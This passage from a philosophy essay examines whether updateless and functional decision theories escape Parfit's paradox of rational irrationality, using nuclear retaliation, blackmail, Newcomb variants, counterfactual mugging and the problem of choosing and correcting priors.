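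A more recent proposal keeps FDT's recommendations but gives up the claim that the acts are rational. It treats FDT as a "commitment theory", which works out what an agent should bind herself to do. Everyone agrees that commitments are sometimes useful. An agent can't foresee every situation in which she will need one, so she should make a single general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been best to have committed to. If she succeeds, she will refuse to pay the blackmailer and will take the box with the bomb. She will act out of something like loyalty to her earlier self, and need not believe that the past depends on her choice or that burning to death is the rational option.

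This account explains more clearly what an agent gains by adopting FDT, and it makes her behaviour in Bomb easier to understand. Unlike an ordinary plan, it also covers threats she never thought about. But it redescribes the gap between the best disposition and the rational act without closing it. Under it, N uses one theory to identify the rational act and another to ensure that N does something else. Parfit's threat-fulfiller already did this in a narrower range of cases.

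Loyalty doesn't give the missing reason either. If N's leaders care about it enough to want to retaliate, they are like the leaders who came to want revenge, and retaliating is no longer worse by their own values. If they don't care about it, they can still ask why they should be faithful now. If their earlier commitment has made them unable to refrain from retaliating, they are like someone who built a machine to retaliate for her.

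The two-questions reading also leaves a disagreement unresolved. An officer who has confirmed the attack and has his hand on the switch wants to know whether to launch, not what kind of officer he should have been. According to FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares present it, it would be irrational not to launch. According to global CDT, he should not launch, although it was good that he was prepared to. Commitment theorists can agree with global CDT about what is rational while hoping that he still does what he was trained to do.

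If FDT is a theory of what the officer should do, it removes the gap between being prepared to launch and launching, because the same calculation supports both. But that calculation counts a peace that he knows he can no longer protect. The arguments from success support being a retaliator, and the simulation argument works only while he doubts that the attack is real, so neither gives him a reason to launch once he is sure it is.

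## When a policy-evaluating agent would still gain from being irrational

Suppose the critics are wrong, and an agent should always do whatever is best according to its prior. N can then intend to retaliate, and go through with it, without doing anything irrational. But followers of UDT or FDT still sometimes have reason to make themselves irrational, including in some cases that involve deterrence.

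### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claims for FDT to "fair" problems. This class is narrower than it may first appear, because the agent's beliefs must be accurate and the outcome must depend only on what she does, or would do, in the problem at hand. The second condition excludes problems that punish people for their decision procedure or for behaving rationally in a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when somebody punishes people in either way, "no decision theory is safe".

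Yudkowsky and Soares describe a rule that tells people to choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. The rule is usually terrible, but its followers do well if a predictor gives prizes only to them. Their success is no reason to adopt the rule. They think Newcomb's problem is different because the predictor doesn't care how people reach their decisions, so anyone can win the million by predictably taking one box.

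In most fair problems, a follower of UDT has nothing to gain from being irrational. If only the policy affects the outcome, two agents with the same policy do equally well in expectation under the prior, however they reason. Madness or a false belief could help an agent only by giving her a better policy, and she already has the best one. This argument assumes that only the policy matters and that the agent can carry out the best policy. Both assumptions hold for N if its attacker responds only to what N would do and N's leaders do what they judge to be rational.

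It is hard to say exactly which problems are fair. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses this game, although the punishment depends only on how people act. Yudkowsky and Soares would compare its result with a CDT agent's result in a version of the game that uses a copy of the CDT agent instead. But they don't know how to find such a counterpart for every problem, and they have no formal test of fairness.

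### The father and the drug

The father who drugs himself to defeat a robber is a good test because the case changes with what the robber can see. Suppose the father assigns a value of 0 to the robber leaving at once, −60 to opening the safe (because the robber may kill the family anyway), and −100 to refusing if the robber carries out his threat. The drug always drives the robber away, but the father does damage worth −5 while he is mad.

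| What the father does | Robber can read his policy | Robber can see only signs of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the safe | −60 | −60 |
| Refuses while sober | 0 | −100 |
| Takes the drug | −5 | −5 |

If the robber can read policies, a father who follows UDT should refuse to open the safe and should not take the drug. The robber will see that threats are useless and leave. A father who followed CDT would need the drug, because he would open the safe once threatened, and the robber would know it.

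The drug also makes the father a poor witness, but he can match this benefit while sober with a policy of never describing a robber who leaves without hurting anyone. Under UDT, he should keep to this policy afterwards, just as the farmer should return his neighbour's help. But the robber has to be very good at reading people. If the robber misjudges sober refusers more than 5 per cent of the time, the father loses more than 5 on average by refusing, and should take the drug instead.

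Suppose the robber can't read policies at all and assumes that any sane father will give in. Parfit suggests that the drug might produce a characteristic look in the eyes. The father would do better to fake the look, but Parfit stipulates that he can't. Under UDT, he should therefore drink the drug, even though he then goes mad and burns his manuscripts.

A policy also specifies what the father does at this moment. The robber would see the same look in the father's eyes whether or not the manuscripts burned, so a policy of burning them protects nobody in any course of events and only loses the manuscripts. N's retaliation is different because the attacker is trying to predict it. Burning the manuscripts is therefore irrational under UDT, as it is for Parfit. The father has good reason to enter a state in which he will act irrationally by UDT's standard, so this is still rational irrationality.

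A defender of UDT could reply that the father can't follow the policy of drinking and then keeping his manuscripts, because the drug prevents it. The best policy he can carry out is to drink and then burn them, so perhaps burning them is rational. But Gauthier reaches the same verdict, and it is no easier to believe when UDT implies it. It also conflicts with Parfit's point that being unable to overcome a disposition doesn't make it rational to act on it. Defenders of UDT must either accept Parfit's point, and agree that the father rationally made himself irrational, or call his mad acts rational.

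The case is not a counterexample to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about fair problems. CDT and EDT also tell the father to drink, so no rival does better, and if the robber sees him drink, the robber may just be responding to what the father does. The case instead violates the assumption that the agent can carry out the best policy. It can therefore be true that no rival does better than a theory in fair problems, even though the theory's followers sometimes need to be irrational.

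Parfit's example of Kate, an overworked writer, shows that a policy-evaluating agent can gain from being irrational even without robbers or predictors. Kate's best policy would be to keep her strong desire to write well and stop work earlier, but she can't stop earlier while she cares so much.

### Rewards for a way of thinking

In other cases, somebody rewards or punishes an agent for her mental states. Gauthier imagined a demon who rewards people for certain beliefs about rationality, and he accepted that it could then be rational to hold false ones. Parfit's example is the belief that, to act rationally, one must be called Bertie and be wearing a pink bow tie. A follower of UDT should acquire this belief if the reward is large enough, and it may then lead her to do foolish things. The case isn't fair, since the demon rewards her for the belief and not for anything she would do.

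Schwarz imagines someone who offers followers of FDT a choice between bad and worse options, but offers followers of CDT excellent ones. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020), a paper on how advanced AI systems might fail, describes a harsher "mind police" case, in which a powerful being destroys any agent it judges to be using a certain decision theory. If the theory is UDT, its followers should try to abandon it before the being inspects them so that they survive, even if they later act in ways that are wrong by UDT's standards.

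Whether such a case is fair can depend on how the punisher identifies his victims. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, the blogger omnizoid describes a demon who pays a billion dollars to everyone who follows CDT or EDT. One reader pointed out that the demon might find out who they are by simulating people in Newcomb's problem. An FDT agent who knew this would take both boxes there, because a billion dollars is worth more than a million. She could do this and still be an FDT agent. She would have reason to change how she thinks only if the demon looked directly at her reasoning.

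### Procreation and Newcomb's Revenge

Two more of Schwarz's cases are harder to classify. In Procreation, a woman is deciding whether to have children, which she knows would make her miserable. She believes her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, she might never have been born, and she would rather exist in misery than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children, while a follower of CDT takes her existence as settled and stays happily childless.

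Suppose a woman values a childless life at 100, a miserable life with children at 80, and never existing at 0. FDT recommends having children if there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the opposite recommendation would have prevented her birth. She then gets 80, while a woman who has the same father but follows CDT gets 100.

Heighn, a defender of FDT who debated the case with omnizoid, called it unfair because the father follows FDT. omnizoid replied that people who take his advice are still better off. Heighn seems right that the case isn't fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, because the same behaviour leads to different outcomes depending on the procedure behind it. If two women would both stay childless, one because FDT recommends it and the other because CDT does, the first might never have been born, but the second would have been. If each woman's father had instead followed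 the same theory as his daughter, the second woman's father would have stayed childless and she would not exist.

Procreation is a more troubling case than the mind police because nobody in it is trying to punish anyone, and children often do think like their parents. But the case doesn't give the woman a reason to make herself irrational. If her decision function led her to convert to CDT and then stay childless, it would have led her father to do the same, provided he had that option too. So by her own reckoning she can't gain by becoming a different kind of person, even though she would have done better to be one from the start.

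Schwarz describes Newcomb's Revenge in a later post, *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. The agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A demon has worked out what she would do in the original Newcomb's problem, and has put a million dollars in the opaque box only if she would take both boxes there. Everyone should take both boxes in this new problem. People who would take one box in the original problem then leave with $1,000, and people who would take both leave with $1,001,000.

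The outcome of the Revenge depends on what the agent would do in a different problem, so Yudkowsky and Soares's definition excludes it. A theory that evaluates whole policies doesn't need to exclude it. Let q be the prior probability of facing Newcomb's problem and r the probability of facing the Revenge, and suppose both predictors are perfect. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000r, and taking both is worth 1,000q + 1,001,000r. Taking one box is better only if q is more than about 1.001 times r. An agent who expects the Revenge more often should take both boxes in both problems, which is what UDT recommends.

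*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, an online defence of FDT, includes a similar calculation for an agent who knows that the Revenge is coming. The demon can catch her only if her simulated version believes that she is facing the ordinary problem. The defence excludes such deception because enough of it can make any decision theory win or lose.

Deterrence has its own plausible version of the Revenge. A policy of retaliating was worth −15 to N, and holding fire was worth −90. Suppose a third country fears nations that would retaliate and may strike them first, which would lower N's payoff by a further 100. Retaliating is then the worse policy if the chance of this strike is above 75 per cent. N can deal with this risk without becoming irrational, by including it in its calculation and choosing a different policy.

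### When others read the face and not the policy

Real attackers often judge a leader by her temperament. Suppose an attacker strikes 10 per cent of nations with stern leaders and 90 per cent of nations with mild ones, and that only stern leaders retaliate. As before, being attacked is worth −100, or −150 with retaliation. Having a stern leader is then worth −15 and having a mild one is worth −90. These are the same values that N's two policies had when the attacker predicted N's response.

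Now, however, the attacker sees that the leader looks stern, and she would look the same even if she were going to hold her fire. A stern leader who held her fire would be worth −10 to her country, so UDT recommends looking stern and not retaliating. If nobody can look stern without becoming someone who retaliates, UDT recommends becoming that person, since −15 is much better than −90. But her retaliation is still irrational under UDT, because holding fire would not have made the attack any more likely, and so she fits Parfit's original description.

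Two nations can face the same odds and losses, yet under UDT retaliation will be rational for one and irrational for the other, depending on how the attacker made his prediction. MacAskill objected to this kind of jump. Omnizoid and Heighn disagree about one of his examples, in which somebody fills the boxes after looking for a physical condition that makes people likely to take one box. Heighn says this person is relying on a mere correlation, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. Omnizoid thinks it can't matter whether a predictor runs someone's reasoning or reads a reliable sign of its result, because the payoffs and odds are the same.

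The sharp difference in verdict is less strange if the leader's choice affects the prediction in only one of the cases. But UDT then has fewer implications for ordinary deterrence than the simple example suggested. MacAskill makes a similar complaint in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, arguing that FDT fails to recommend taking one box in most instances of Newcomb's problem.

The same difficulty affects promises. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds someone dying of thirst in the desert and will take her to town only if he believes that she will pay him when they arrive. Defenders of FDT say that she should pay, and that this is why she gets the lift. Readers of *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* objected that a human driver relies on cues such as facial expressions and doesn't run her algorithm. One added that a follower of FDT would then spend $50 on a temporary false belief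 that she was going to pay the driver $100. If her face shows whether she believes she will pay, but not whether she actually will, the false belief saves her, and FDT gives her no reason to pay once it wears off.

### Leaders who accept the theory and can't launch

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents needn't bind themselves in advance. This holds for an agent who always acts on her calculations, but a human general might accept every step of the argument for retaliating and still be unable to do it when the time came. If the attacker knew her well, he would predict this, and her belief in UDT would not deter him.

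Other readers of *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* doubted that people can commit themselves in advance. Someone who resolves today to wash the dishes tomorrow still has to decide tomorrow, and can ignore the resolution. Schwarz describes a stronger capacity, which he calls binding, that would turn a person's later self into an automaton carrying out the plan. He has some sympathy with the view that ideally rational agents would have it. A general who could bind herself would launch without deciding to, so there would be no irrational choice to explain. Most generals can't bind themselves, and would need Kavka's machine or some kind of re-education.

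If re-education works exactly as intended, the result can be rational under UDT. The general retaliates when the best policy requires it, even if she does so out of hatred, and the training has only cured her of a weakness. But training harsh enough to make her launch after a real attack might also make her launch after a border skirmish, which no good policy would include. The training could still be worth having if skirmishes were rare, and she would then be rationally irrational in much the same way as the islander who ignored one threat too many.

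Without the training, UDT implies that she is irrational not to fire. She accepts that she should fire but doesn't, and millions of people live as a result. Critics of the theory will think that her reluctance led her to a better choice than her beliefs would have.

### Can the restriction be justified?

FDT's defenders reply that no theory could escape punishments aimed at its own followers. One of Schwarz's readers argued that FDT can change an agent's decisions but not the theory she started with, so such cases can't count against it. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* adds that for every demon who rewards CDT, we can imagine another who rewards FDT, so the unfair cases cancel out, leaving only the fair ones. The post pairs Newcomb's Revenge with "Newcomb's Apology", in which the demon gives the million to people who would take one box in the original problem. An FDT agent gets $1,001,000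 there, and a CDT agent gets $1,000.

This argument depends on which cases we pair. Schwarz sees the Revenge as the mirror image of Newcomb's problem, and if those two cancel out, FDT loses one of its best examples. A reader told him that problems like Newcomb's are much more common, because people constantly predict one another's behavior to decide whom to trust. That may well be true, but it concerns how often the cases occur, not whether they are symmetrical. Schwarz answered that the case for FDT may depend on too simple a picture of what people want, since they also care about integrity and each other.

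Schwarz's main objection is that the definition of fairness has been tailored to FDT. A defender of EDT could say that an outcome depends on a choice whenever the choice is evidence for it, and EDT often does better by that standard. A defender of CDT could say that Newcomb's predictor punishes people for choosing the most useful act available. Each theory then wins under its own definition of fairness. This seems a good objection to using fair problems to decide between theories. Yudkowsky and Soares are still drawing a real distinction, because behaving differently would win the million in Newcomb's problem but wouldn't save anyone from the mind police. But that distinction doesn't settle whether a prize for being predictable gives someone who has already received it a reason to act as predicted.

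Parfit thought that rewards for irrationality were no objection to a theory of rationality. Gauthier had recommended his own theory partly because, under the Self-interest Theory, being rational could be a curse. Gauthier conceded that his theory had the same drawback if someone directly rewarded irrational thinking, but said that no theory could avoid this. Parfit replied that a theory could easily avoid it by counting reasoning as rational whenever it is in our interests. Crazy reasoning would then be rational whenever it was useful, which would make the theory worse. A good theory, he said, should accept that irrational thinking and irrational acts can both benefit us.

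Defenders of FDT who say that no theory is safe from demons and the mind police accept that an agent can sometimes gain by being irrational. They therefore need a further reason to hold it against CDT that its followers would gain by becoming threat-fulfillers. omnizoid thinks that cases like the billion-dollar demon provide a "knock-down argument" that being rational doesn't always benefit the agent. They do, but Yudkowsky and Soares had already granted that. They can still say that a theory is less excusable when its followers could have done better simply by being disposed to act differently.

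## Does the choice of prior bring the paradox back?

An agent who follows UDT carries out the policy that is best on her prior, but her prior may be a poor one. Critics can therefore argue that UDT does not close the gap between the best policy and the best act:

1. Whether UDT recommends carrying out a failed threat depends on the agent's prior.
2. UDT does not settle which prior is right.
3. So she may discover, after her threat has failed, that her prior was mistaken and that a better one would have favoured a different policy.
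4. UDT still evaluates her policies on the original prior, so it recommends carrying out the threat.
5. If she does so, she again does what she knows to be worse.

Schwarz and MacAskill objected that agents do badly by sticking to a policy that was good beforehand, but the agent in this argument sticks to a policy she now realises was bad from the start.

### Attackers whom nothing deters

In the basic example, the attacker reads N's policy correctly 90 per cent of the time and never attacks if he expects retaliation. Suppose instead that a share u of attackers attack regardless of what they read, perhaps because they are fanatics.

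If N's policy is to retaliate, N loses 15 on average against the other attackers, as before, and 150 against the fanatics. The policy is worth −15(1 − u) − 150u, or −15 − 135u. A policy of not retaliating is worth −90(1 − u) − 100u, or −90 − 10u. Retaliating is the better policy only when u is below 0.6.

| Share of fanatics (u) | Policy of retaliating | Policy of holding fire |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15 | −90 |
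| 0.3 | −55.5 | −93 |
| 0.6 | −96 | −96 |
| 0.8 | −123 | −98 |

This would not change much if attackers were better at reading N. Even if non-fanatics never misread N, retaliating would be the better policy only if fanatics made up less than two-thirds of attackers.

Suppose two nations face the same losses, but one has a prior that puts u at 0.3 and the other has a prior that puts it at 0.8. Each is then attacked. The first nation expected attacks from the 30 per cent who are fanatics and from a tenth of the other 70 per cent, who would misread it. It should now be 0.3/0.37, or about 81 per cent, confident that its attacker was a fanatic. The second nation expected attacks from the 80 per cent who are fanatics and from nine-tenths of the rest, so it should be 0.8/0.98, or about 82 per cent, confident. The two nations now agree almost exactly about who attacked them, and they agree about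 what they would lose by retaliating. Yet UDT recommends that the first retaliate and the second not.

A defender of UDT can accept this result. Two people who disagree about a horse's chances can both bet sensibly, and they will owe different sums after the race even though they then agree about which horse won. To show that something has gone wrong, an objector has to describe a nation that rejects its own prior.

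### Evidence that the prior allowed for

An agent can learn that fanatics are common, and act on it, without rejecting its prior. Suppose N thinks u is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.8, and both sides can consult records of past wars that will show which is right. If N ignores the records, it can use the average, 0.55. Always retaliating is then worth −89.25 and never retaliating −95.5. Retaliating only if the records show 0.3 is worth −76.75, because an attacker who has seen the same records predicts how N will respond to them. This is the best of the three policies, so UDT recommends not retaliating if the records show 0.8.

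Yudkowsky says that, from an updateless standpoint, all learning is reacting to new information as one's past self would have wanted. He thinks a rational agent can learn a fact without abandoning a good policy, so she never needs to stay ignorant unless somebody perversely punishes her for knowing something.

This helps with Parfit's islander, who died because he ignored a threat that the villain made absent-mindedly. In *Desirable dispositions and rational actions*, an online discussion of a similar case, one commenter suggests that a better disposition is to ignore threats unless they obviously result from a mental slip. Gauthier worried that exceptions would weaken a disposition by inviting threats that fitted them. But this exception wouldn't encourage anybody to threaten the islander if nobody could fake a slip. If the islander's prior included such slips, UDT could recommend the exception,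 and he would hand over the coconut and live.

### A mistake in the prior itself

But the islander may never have thought of slips, in which case his policy will make no exception for them. N's planners might make a similar mistake. Suppose they assumed that nobody would attack a nation if they expected it to retaliate, and so in effect put u at 0. When fanatics attack, the planners realise they overlooked something obvious and should have put u at 0.8 on the evidence they had at the time.

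On the original prior of N's planners, retaliating was worth −15 and holding fire −90. On the prior they now think they should have had, retaliating is worth −123 and holding fire −98. If N retaliates, it suffers −150 instead of −100, and its planners can't defend this as keeping to a good bet. Demski compared the agent who takes the box with the bomb to a gambler who accepted excellent odds and lost, but N's planners accepted bad odds because they had misjudged them. They also can't appeal to the success of nations like theirs, because if u really is 0.8, nations that retaliate do worse on average than nations that don't.

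*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, an online essay, argues that a prior which captures nothing about reality is just a set of mistaken beliefs. An agent who updates will usually move away from a bad prior as evidence comes in, and according to the essay, reasonable priors should eventually converge. But an updateless agent may keep acting on a bad prior forever.

The essay also reports that supporters of UDT disagree about how early the prior should be. If N uses the probabilities it had the evening before the attack, it can use everything its spies had discovered by then. If it starts from the probabilities it had at its founding, it can use that intelligence only through a policy for responding to it. The most extreme view takes the prior from before the agent existed, in case somebody examined her design when deciding whether to create her. She would then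 have to choose her policies knowing only what pure reason could establish about the universe.

Demski, who is sympathetic to UDT, raises a related difficulty. Examples usually give the agent a prior that matches the problem, without explaining how she got it. N presumably learned that attackers read its policy correctly 90 per cent of the time, so the "prior" in the worked example already reflects a good deal of updating. If N went back to an earlier and broader prior, possibilities it has since ruled out could affect what it should do.

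Demski illustrates this with a prior that gives a 50 per cent chance to a world of lizards who reward agents for following theories that update. UDT then recommends behaving like an updating agent on Earth, if the lizards' rewards are large enough. N's prior could similarly give a 1 per cent chance to a world in which a powerful being gives a benefit worth 10,000 to nations whose policy is to hold fire. Suppose N has since learned that it does not live in that world, and so knows it will never receive the benefit. UDT still recommends holding fire, because on the prior that policy gains an expected 100 from this possibility, while retaliating gains only about 74 from all the others.

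### A coin and a digit of pi

An agent's prior can also be wrong about mathematics. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updatelessness, approaches this through counterfactual mugging. In his version, a reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she receives $1,000, provided she would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 (half of $1,000 minus half of $100), and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Under UDT, she should pay even after seeing heads.

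The same problem can be posed with the trillionth digit of pi in place of the coin. If the digit is even, the agent can pay $100. If it is odd, she receives $1,000, provided she would have paid had it been even. She has some guarantee that the predictor did not pick the digit to cheat her. Before she calculates the digit, she has no reason to think it more likely to be even than odd, so a policy of paying again has an expected value of $450. She then calculates it and finds that it is even. If she is updateless about mathematics as well as about coins, she should still pay.

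Unlike the coin, which could have landed tails, the digit could never have been odd, so she gives up $100 for the sake of an impossible world. Yudkowsky and Soares already had trouble explaining what would follow if a calculator's correct answer had been different. An agent who is updateless about logical facts has to keep giving such impossibilities weight in her decisions even after she discovers that they are impossible.

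The essay on Bayesianism takes this as a strong reason to doubt UDT, because a single mathematical mistake could make an agent follow a foolish strategy forever. Suppose N's planners correctly put u at 0.8 but made an algebra mistake and concluded that retaliating was the better policy whenever u was below 0.9. If they were certain of their algebra, they would have made no plan for what to do if they found a mistake. A nation that refused to update even on mathematics would then retaliate even after a clerk had pointed out the error.

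Demski imagines a predictor who comes back every week, citing the same coin toss, and asks for another $100. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have paid $10,000 a week to an agent who would have kept paying after losing the toss. Judged by the prior, the hundredth payment is as good a bargain as the first, so UDT recommends paying every time. Demski suspects that by then many people would feel foolish for spending so much on a world that never existed, and even more foolish if the bet were about a digit of pi.

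Demski sketches a compromise in which the agent's two possible selves, one for each result, bargain like people with separate interests. Suppose the predictor will come five times and the agent has $500. One rule for fair bargaining is to maximise the product of what the two sides end up with. If she pays twice, she has $300 if she loses and $20,500 if she wins, and the product is higher than for any other number of payments. If she pays all five times, the losing side has nothing and the product is zero. Under this rule, she should pay twice and then stop. Demski admits that the idea needs to be worked out properly. It also abandons the principle that made paying seem rational, since the third payment has the same expected value on the prior as each of the first two.

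### Learning and strategic advantage

Soto thinks these cases reveal a trade-off that no decision theory can avoid. An agent who lets her acts depend on a piece of information can fit them better to her circumstances. But if other people can predict how she will respond to it, they may be able to exploit her.

N faces this trade-off if, after an attack, it can tell whether the attacker was a fanatic. When u is 0.3, retaliating against everyone except fanatics is worth −40.5, while retaliating against everyone is worth −55.5. The selective policy does better because it still deters the attackers whom N can deter and spares N some useless retaliation. But if the other attackers can disguise themselves as fanatics, the policy no longer deters them, and its value falls to −93, the same as never retaliating. N should therefore ignore the signs of fanaticism if it thinks there is more than about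 a 29 per cent chance that attackers can fake them.

This example also shows how Soto answers Yudkowsky. He agrees that an updateless agent can learn whatever she likes, but she must decide whether to let a later act depend on what she learns. He argues that no rule can settle this independently of her beliefs. A nation will respond to the signs if it thinks disguises are rare, but not if it thinks they are common. In either case it reacts to the evidence as its past self would have wanted, so its reaction may be badly wrong if its past self misjudged how common disguises are.

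Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the trade-off by first learning everything and then deciding what to use. The agent's decision about what to use would depend on everything it had learned, so others could exploit that dependence instead. If the decision didn't depend on what it had learned, the agent would be updateless again.

One of Soto's readers proposed updating on the results of calculations but not on observations. An agent who did this would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. She would pay after seeing the coin but not after calculating the digit of pi, so she would give up the $450 the second bet was worth in advance. Soto doubts there is a sharp line between mathematical and empirical information, and doesn't expect every other agent to respect one. The proposal would let N's planners correct their algebra. It is less clear whether it would let them allow for fanatics,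 since they could have thought of fanatics without observing anything but noticed them only because of an attack.

Dai has become less confident in UDT, the theory he invented. In 2023 he wrote that he was "really not sure" it was on the right track, and he suggested that this line of thought had shown decision theory to be more puzzling than anyone had realised. One problem he listed was how to make sense of updatelessness about logic. Another was that humans, unlike the algorithms in his original proposal, have no access to their own source code, so it is unclear how they should reason about whose decisions depend on theirs.

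He also described a population made up mostly of UDT agents, with a few CDT agents whom nobody can identify. Pairs chosen at random play the prisoner's dilemma once. The UDT agents cooperate because most agents they might meet reason as they do, and the CDT agents do better by betraying them. A CDT agent in this population has no reason to want to become a UDT agent. This weakens Demski's argument, in his reply to MacAskill, that followers of other theories would often choose to switch.

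In the discussion that followed, Dai wrote that he would be unsatisfied if the choice of prior turned out to be arbitrary. Another researcher answered that no prior is best in every possible universe, because agents with a given prior will do well in the universes that suit it. If the choice is arbitrary, UDT does not determine which of the two nations has the right policy.

### Correcting the prior without updating

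*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes a version of updatelessness for agents who discover that their prior left something out. The paper distinguishes uncertainty about a possibility, where the agent has given it some probability, from unawareness, where the agent has never thought of it.

Their example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. A predictor moves first, and Alice sees his move before making hers. A normal predictor foresees perfectly how she would respond, and swerves if she would dare no matter what he did. A "crazy" predictor always dares. If both dare, Alice loses 10. If he dares and she swerves, she loses 1, and if he swerves and she dares, she loses nothing.

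Let p be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy. A policy of always daring is worth −10p to Alice, because only crazy predictors will crash into her. A policy of swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1, because normal predictors will take advantage of it. Always daring is therefore the better policy only when p is less than one-tenth. The crazy predictors are like the fanatics who attack N. The threshold is much lower than the 0.6 in N's case because a crash is ten times as bad for Alice as giving way, while retaliating increases N's losses only by half.

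Suppose it has never occurred to Alice that a predictor might be crazy. She plans always to dare, expects the predictor to swerve, and is astonished when he doesn't. If she is closed-minded, she ignores the new possibility and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start, had she thought of them, and then follows the policy that is best on this revised prior. If she should have treated the two types as equally likely, p is one-half and she should swerve. (Macé and colleagues use equal probabilities only as a simple illustration. They think it more realistic to consider how predictors of each type might have come about.)

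Open-minded updatelessness is still very different from ordinary updating. Suppose Alice concludes that she should have given crazy predictors one chance in twenty. Always daring was then the better policy after all, with an expected payoff of −0.5 against −1, so she should dare now. But a normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved. This one has not, so it must be crazy, and Alice knows that she will crash. Open-mindedness can correct a faulty prior, but an open-minded agent who started with the right prior will still knowingly make things worse for herself, which is what Parfit considered irrational.

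The same is true of N. Planners who had set u at 0 would hold their fire if they decided it should have been 0.8. If they decided it should have been 0.2, they would still retaliate, because under that prior, retaliating was worth −42 and holding fire was worth −92.

Open-mindedness can also make Alice exploitable. A normal predictor may dare because he expects this to make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always follow the best policy on her revised prior and also avoid this kind of exploitation. They describe an agent who refuses to change her policy whenever doing so would make her exploitable. This agent would keep daring, and would crash if the predictor was crazy. They prefer the exploitable agent. If Alice accepts her revised prior, she should also accept occasional losses to a cunning predictor, which the value of −1 already includes.

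They leave open how an agent should set her revised prior. One popular rule is that the possibilities she already had in mind should keep the same probabilities relative to one another. Critics point out that becoming aware of something new can be evidence about the old possibilities. For instance, when N's planners first think of fanatics, they may also begin to doubt that other attackers read N's policy carefully.

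N faces a further difficulty because the attack is what makes the planners think of fanatics. They have to let it remind them that fanatics exist without counting it as evidence of how common fanatics are, because counting it would be ordinary updating. People who have just suffered a surprise attack will find it hard to work out what they should have believed the day before, and will probably exaggerate how obvious the danger was.

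### The standpoint from which to judge a policy

Parfit's principles A, B and C also differ in how they assess a disposition: by what the agent reasonably believed when she acquired it (A), by whether acquiring it has benefited her overall (B), or by whether having it is benefiting her now (C).

UDT is closest to A, because it uses earlier probabilities and ignores how things turned out. But A requires the earlier belief to have been reasonable, whereas UDT uses its fixed prior even if that prior was careless. Open-minded updatelessness is between A and B. An open-minded agent uses what she knows now to judge whether her policy was a good bet, but ignores whether it paid off. The table shows what N should do if this is the first attack it has faced, so that its disposition has brought no earlier benefit.

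| Standard | N's prior was sound | N's prior overlooked that fanatics are common |
|---|---|---|
| A | Retaliate | Retaliate, if the prior was reasonable at the time |
| B | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| C | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| UDT with a fixed prior | Retaliate | Retaliate |
| Open-minded updatelessness | Retaliate | Hold fire |

Under B, a disposition's failure can be reason enough to drop it. An open-minded agent needs a stronger reason, since she has to show that she should never have adopted the policy. This distinction is principled, because losing a bet does not show that it was foolish to make. But it doesn't answer Parfit's objection to A, that a disposition can be reasonably expected to be best without it being rational to act on it. The objection still applies with a perfect prior, because that prior gives weight to the possibility that the threat keeps the peace, and N knows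 that it hasn't.

### A problem for every Bayesian theory?

Defenders of UDT can reply that every theory that uses probabilities depends on a prior. One reader made this point to Demski about his lizard example. An agent who updates in the ordinary way might start out convinced that God rewards people after death for not eating apples, and avoid apples all her life.

The general point is right. De Canson, in *Beliefs about unobserved*, describes subjective Bayesianism as the view that rationality requires agents to be logically omniscient, meaning that they know all the truths of logic, and requires nothing else of their beliefs. Both claims face serious objections, although De Canson finds the view more attractive than its critics do. A logically omniscient agent would never have been unsure of the digit of pi, so the puzzle about it would not arise, but no real agent is logically omniscient.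 People often choose statistical models partly for mathematical convenience, and the Cambridge Machine Learning Group (2021) warns that small inaccuracies in a model can greatly change the conclusions and decisions drawn from it.

Ordinary Bayesians also have trouble replacing a prior that turns out to be faulty. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, considers a decision-maker whose model fails a statistical test and who wants to replace it. Replacing it violates the rule for updating and exposes the decision-maker to a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But Weinstein shows that these losses are small if the decision-maker rarely changes models. This is some comfort to defenders of open-minded updatelessness, because it suggests that an agent can occasionally repair her prior while keeping most of the benefits of consistency.

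Still, Demski seems right that UDT has the problem in a worse form. An updating agent who takes the apple-hating God seriously can lower that hypothesis's probability as evidence comes in. Under UDT, evidence about which world N lives in doesn't reduce the weight of the world that rewards holding fire. The general reply also conceals that CDT, which depends on probabilities in most decisions, doesn't depend on them when N decides whether to retaliate. Once the missiles have landed, retaliating gives −150 and holding fire −100 whatever N's prior was. UDT's answer does depend on u, which adds a possible source of error.

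Whether the choice of prior brings the paradox back depends on the version of UDT. If the prior is fixed, N's planners must call it rational to retaliate because of odds that they themselves reject. They could avoid contradiction by defining "rational" as "best on the original prior", but then hardly anyone would care whether their acts were rational in that sense. If they may correct the prior, that conflict disappears. UDT still depends on a prior, as other theories do, and there is still the old dispute about whether to act on a good bet that has failed.

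Even then, an open-minded agent can have reason to make herself closed-minded. Macé and colleagues mention that she might want to do so if she expected to acquire beliefs that she doesn't now endorse, or if others could predict a closed-minded agent more easily. Suppose N thinks there are no fanatics, but that one attacker in five could attack and then convince an open-minded N that it should have expected fanatics. N would not retaliate against these attackers, so its prospects would fall from −15 to −32, and it would do better to make itself closed-minded. It might then discover a real flaw in its prior and still retaliate. By the standard of open-minded updatelessness, N would be acting irrationally because of a disposition that it was rational to acquire.

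## Does the timing of commitment bring the paradox back?

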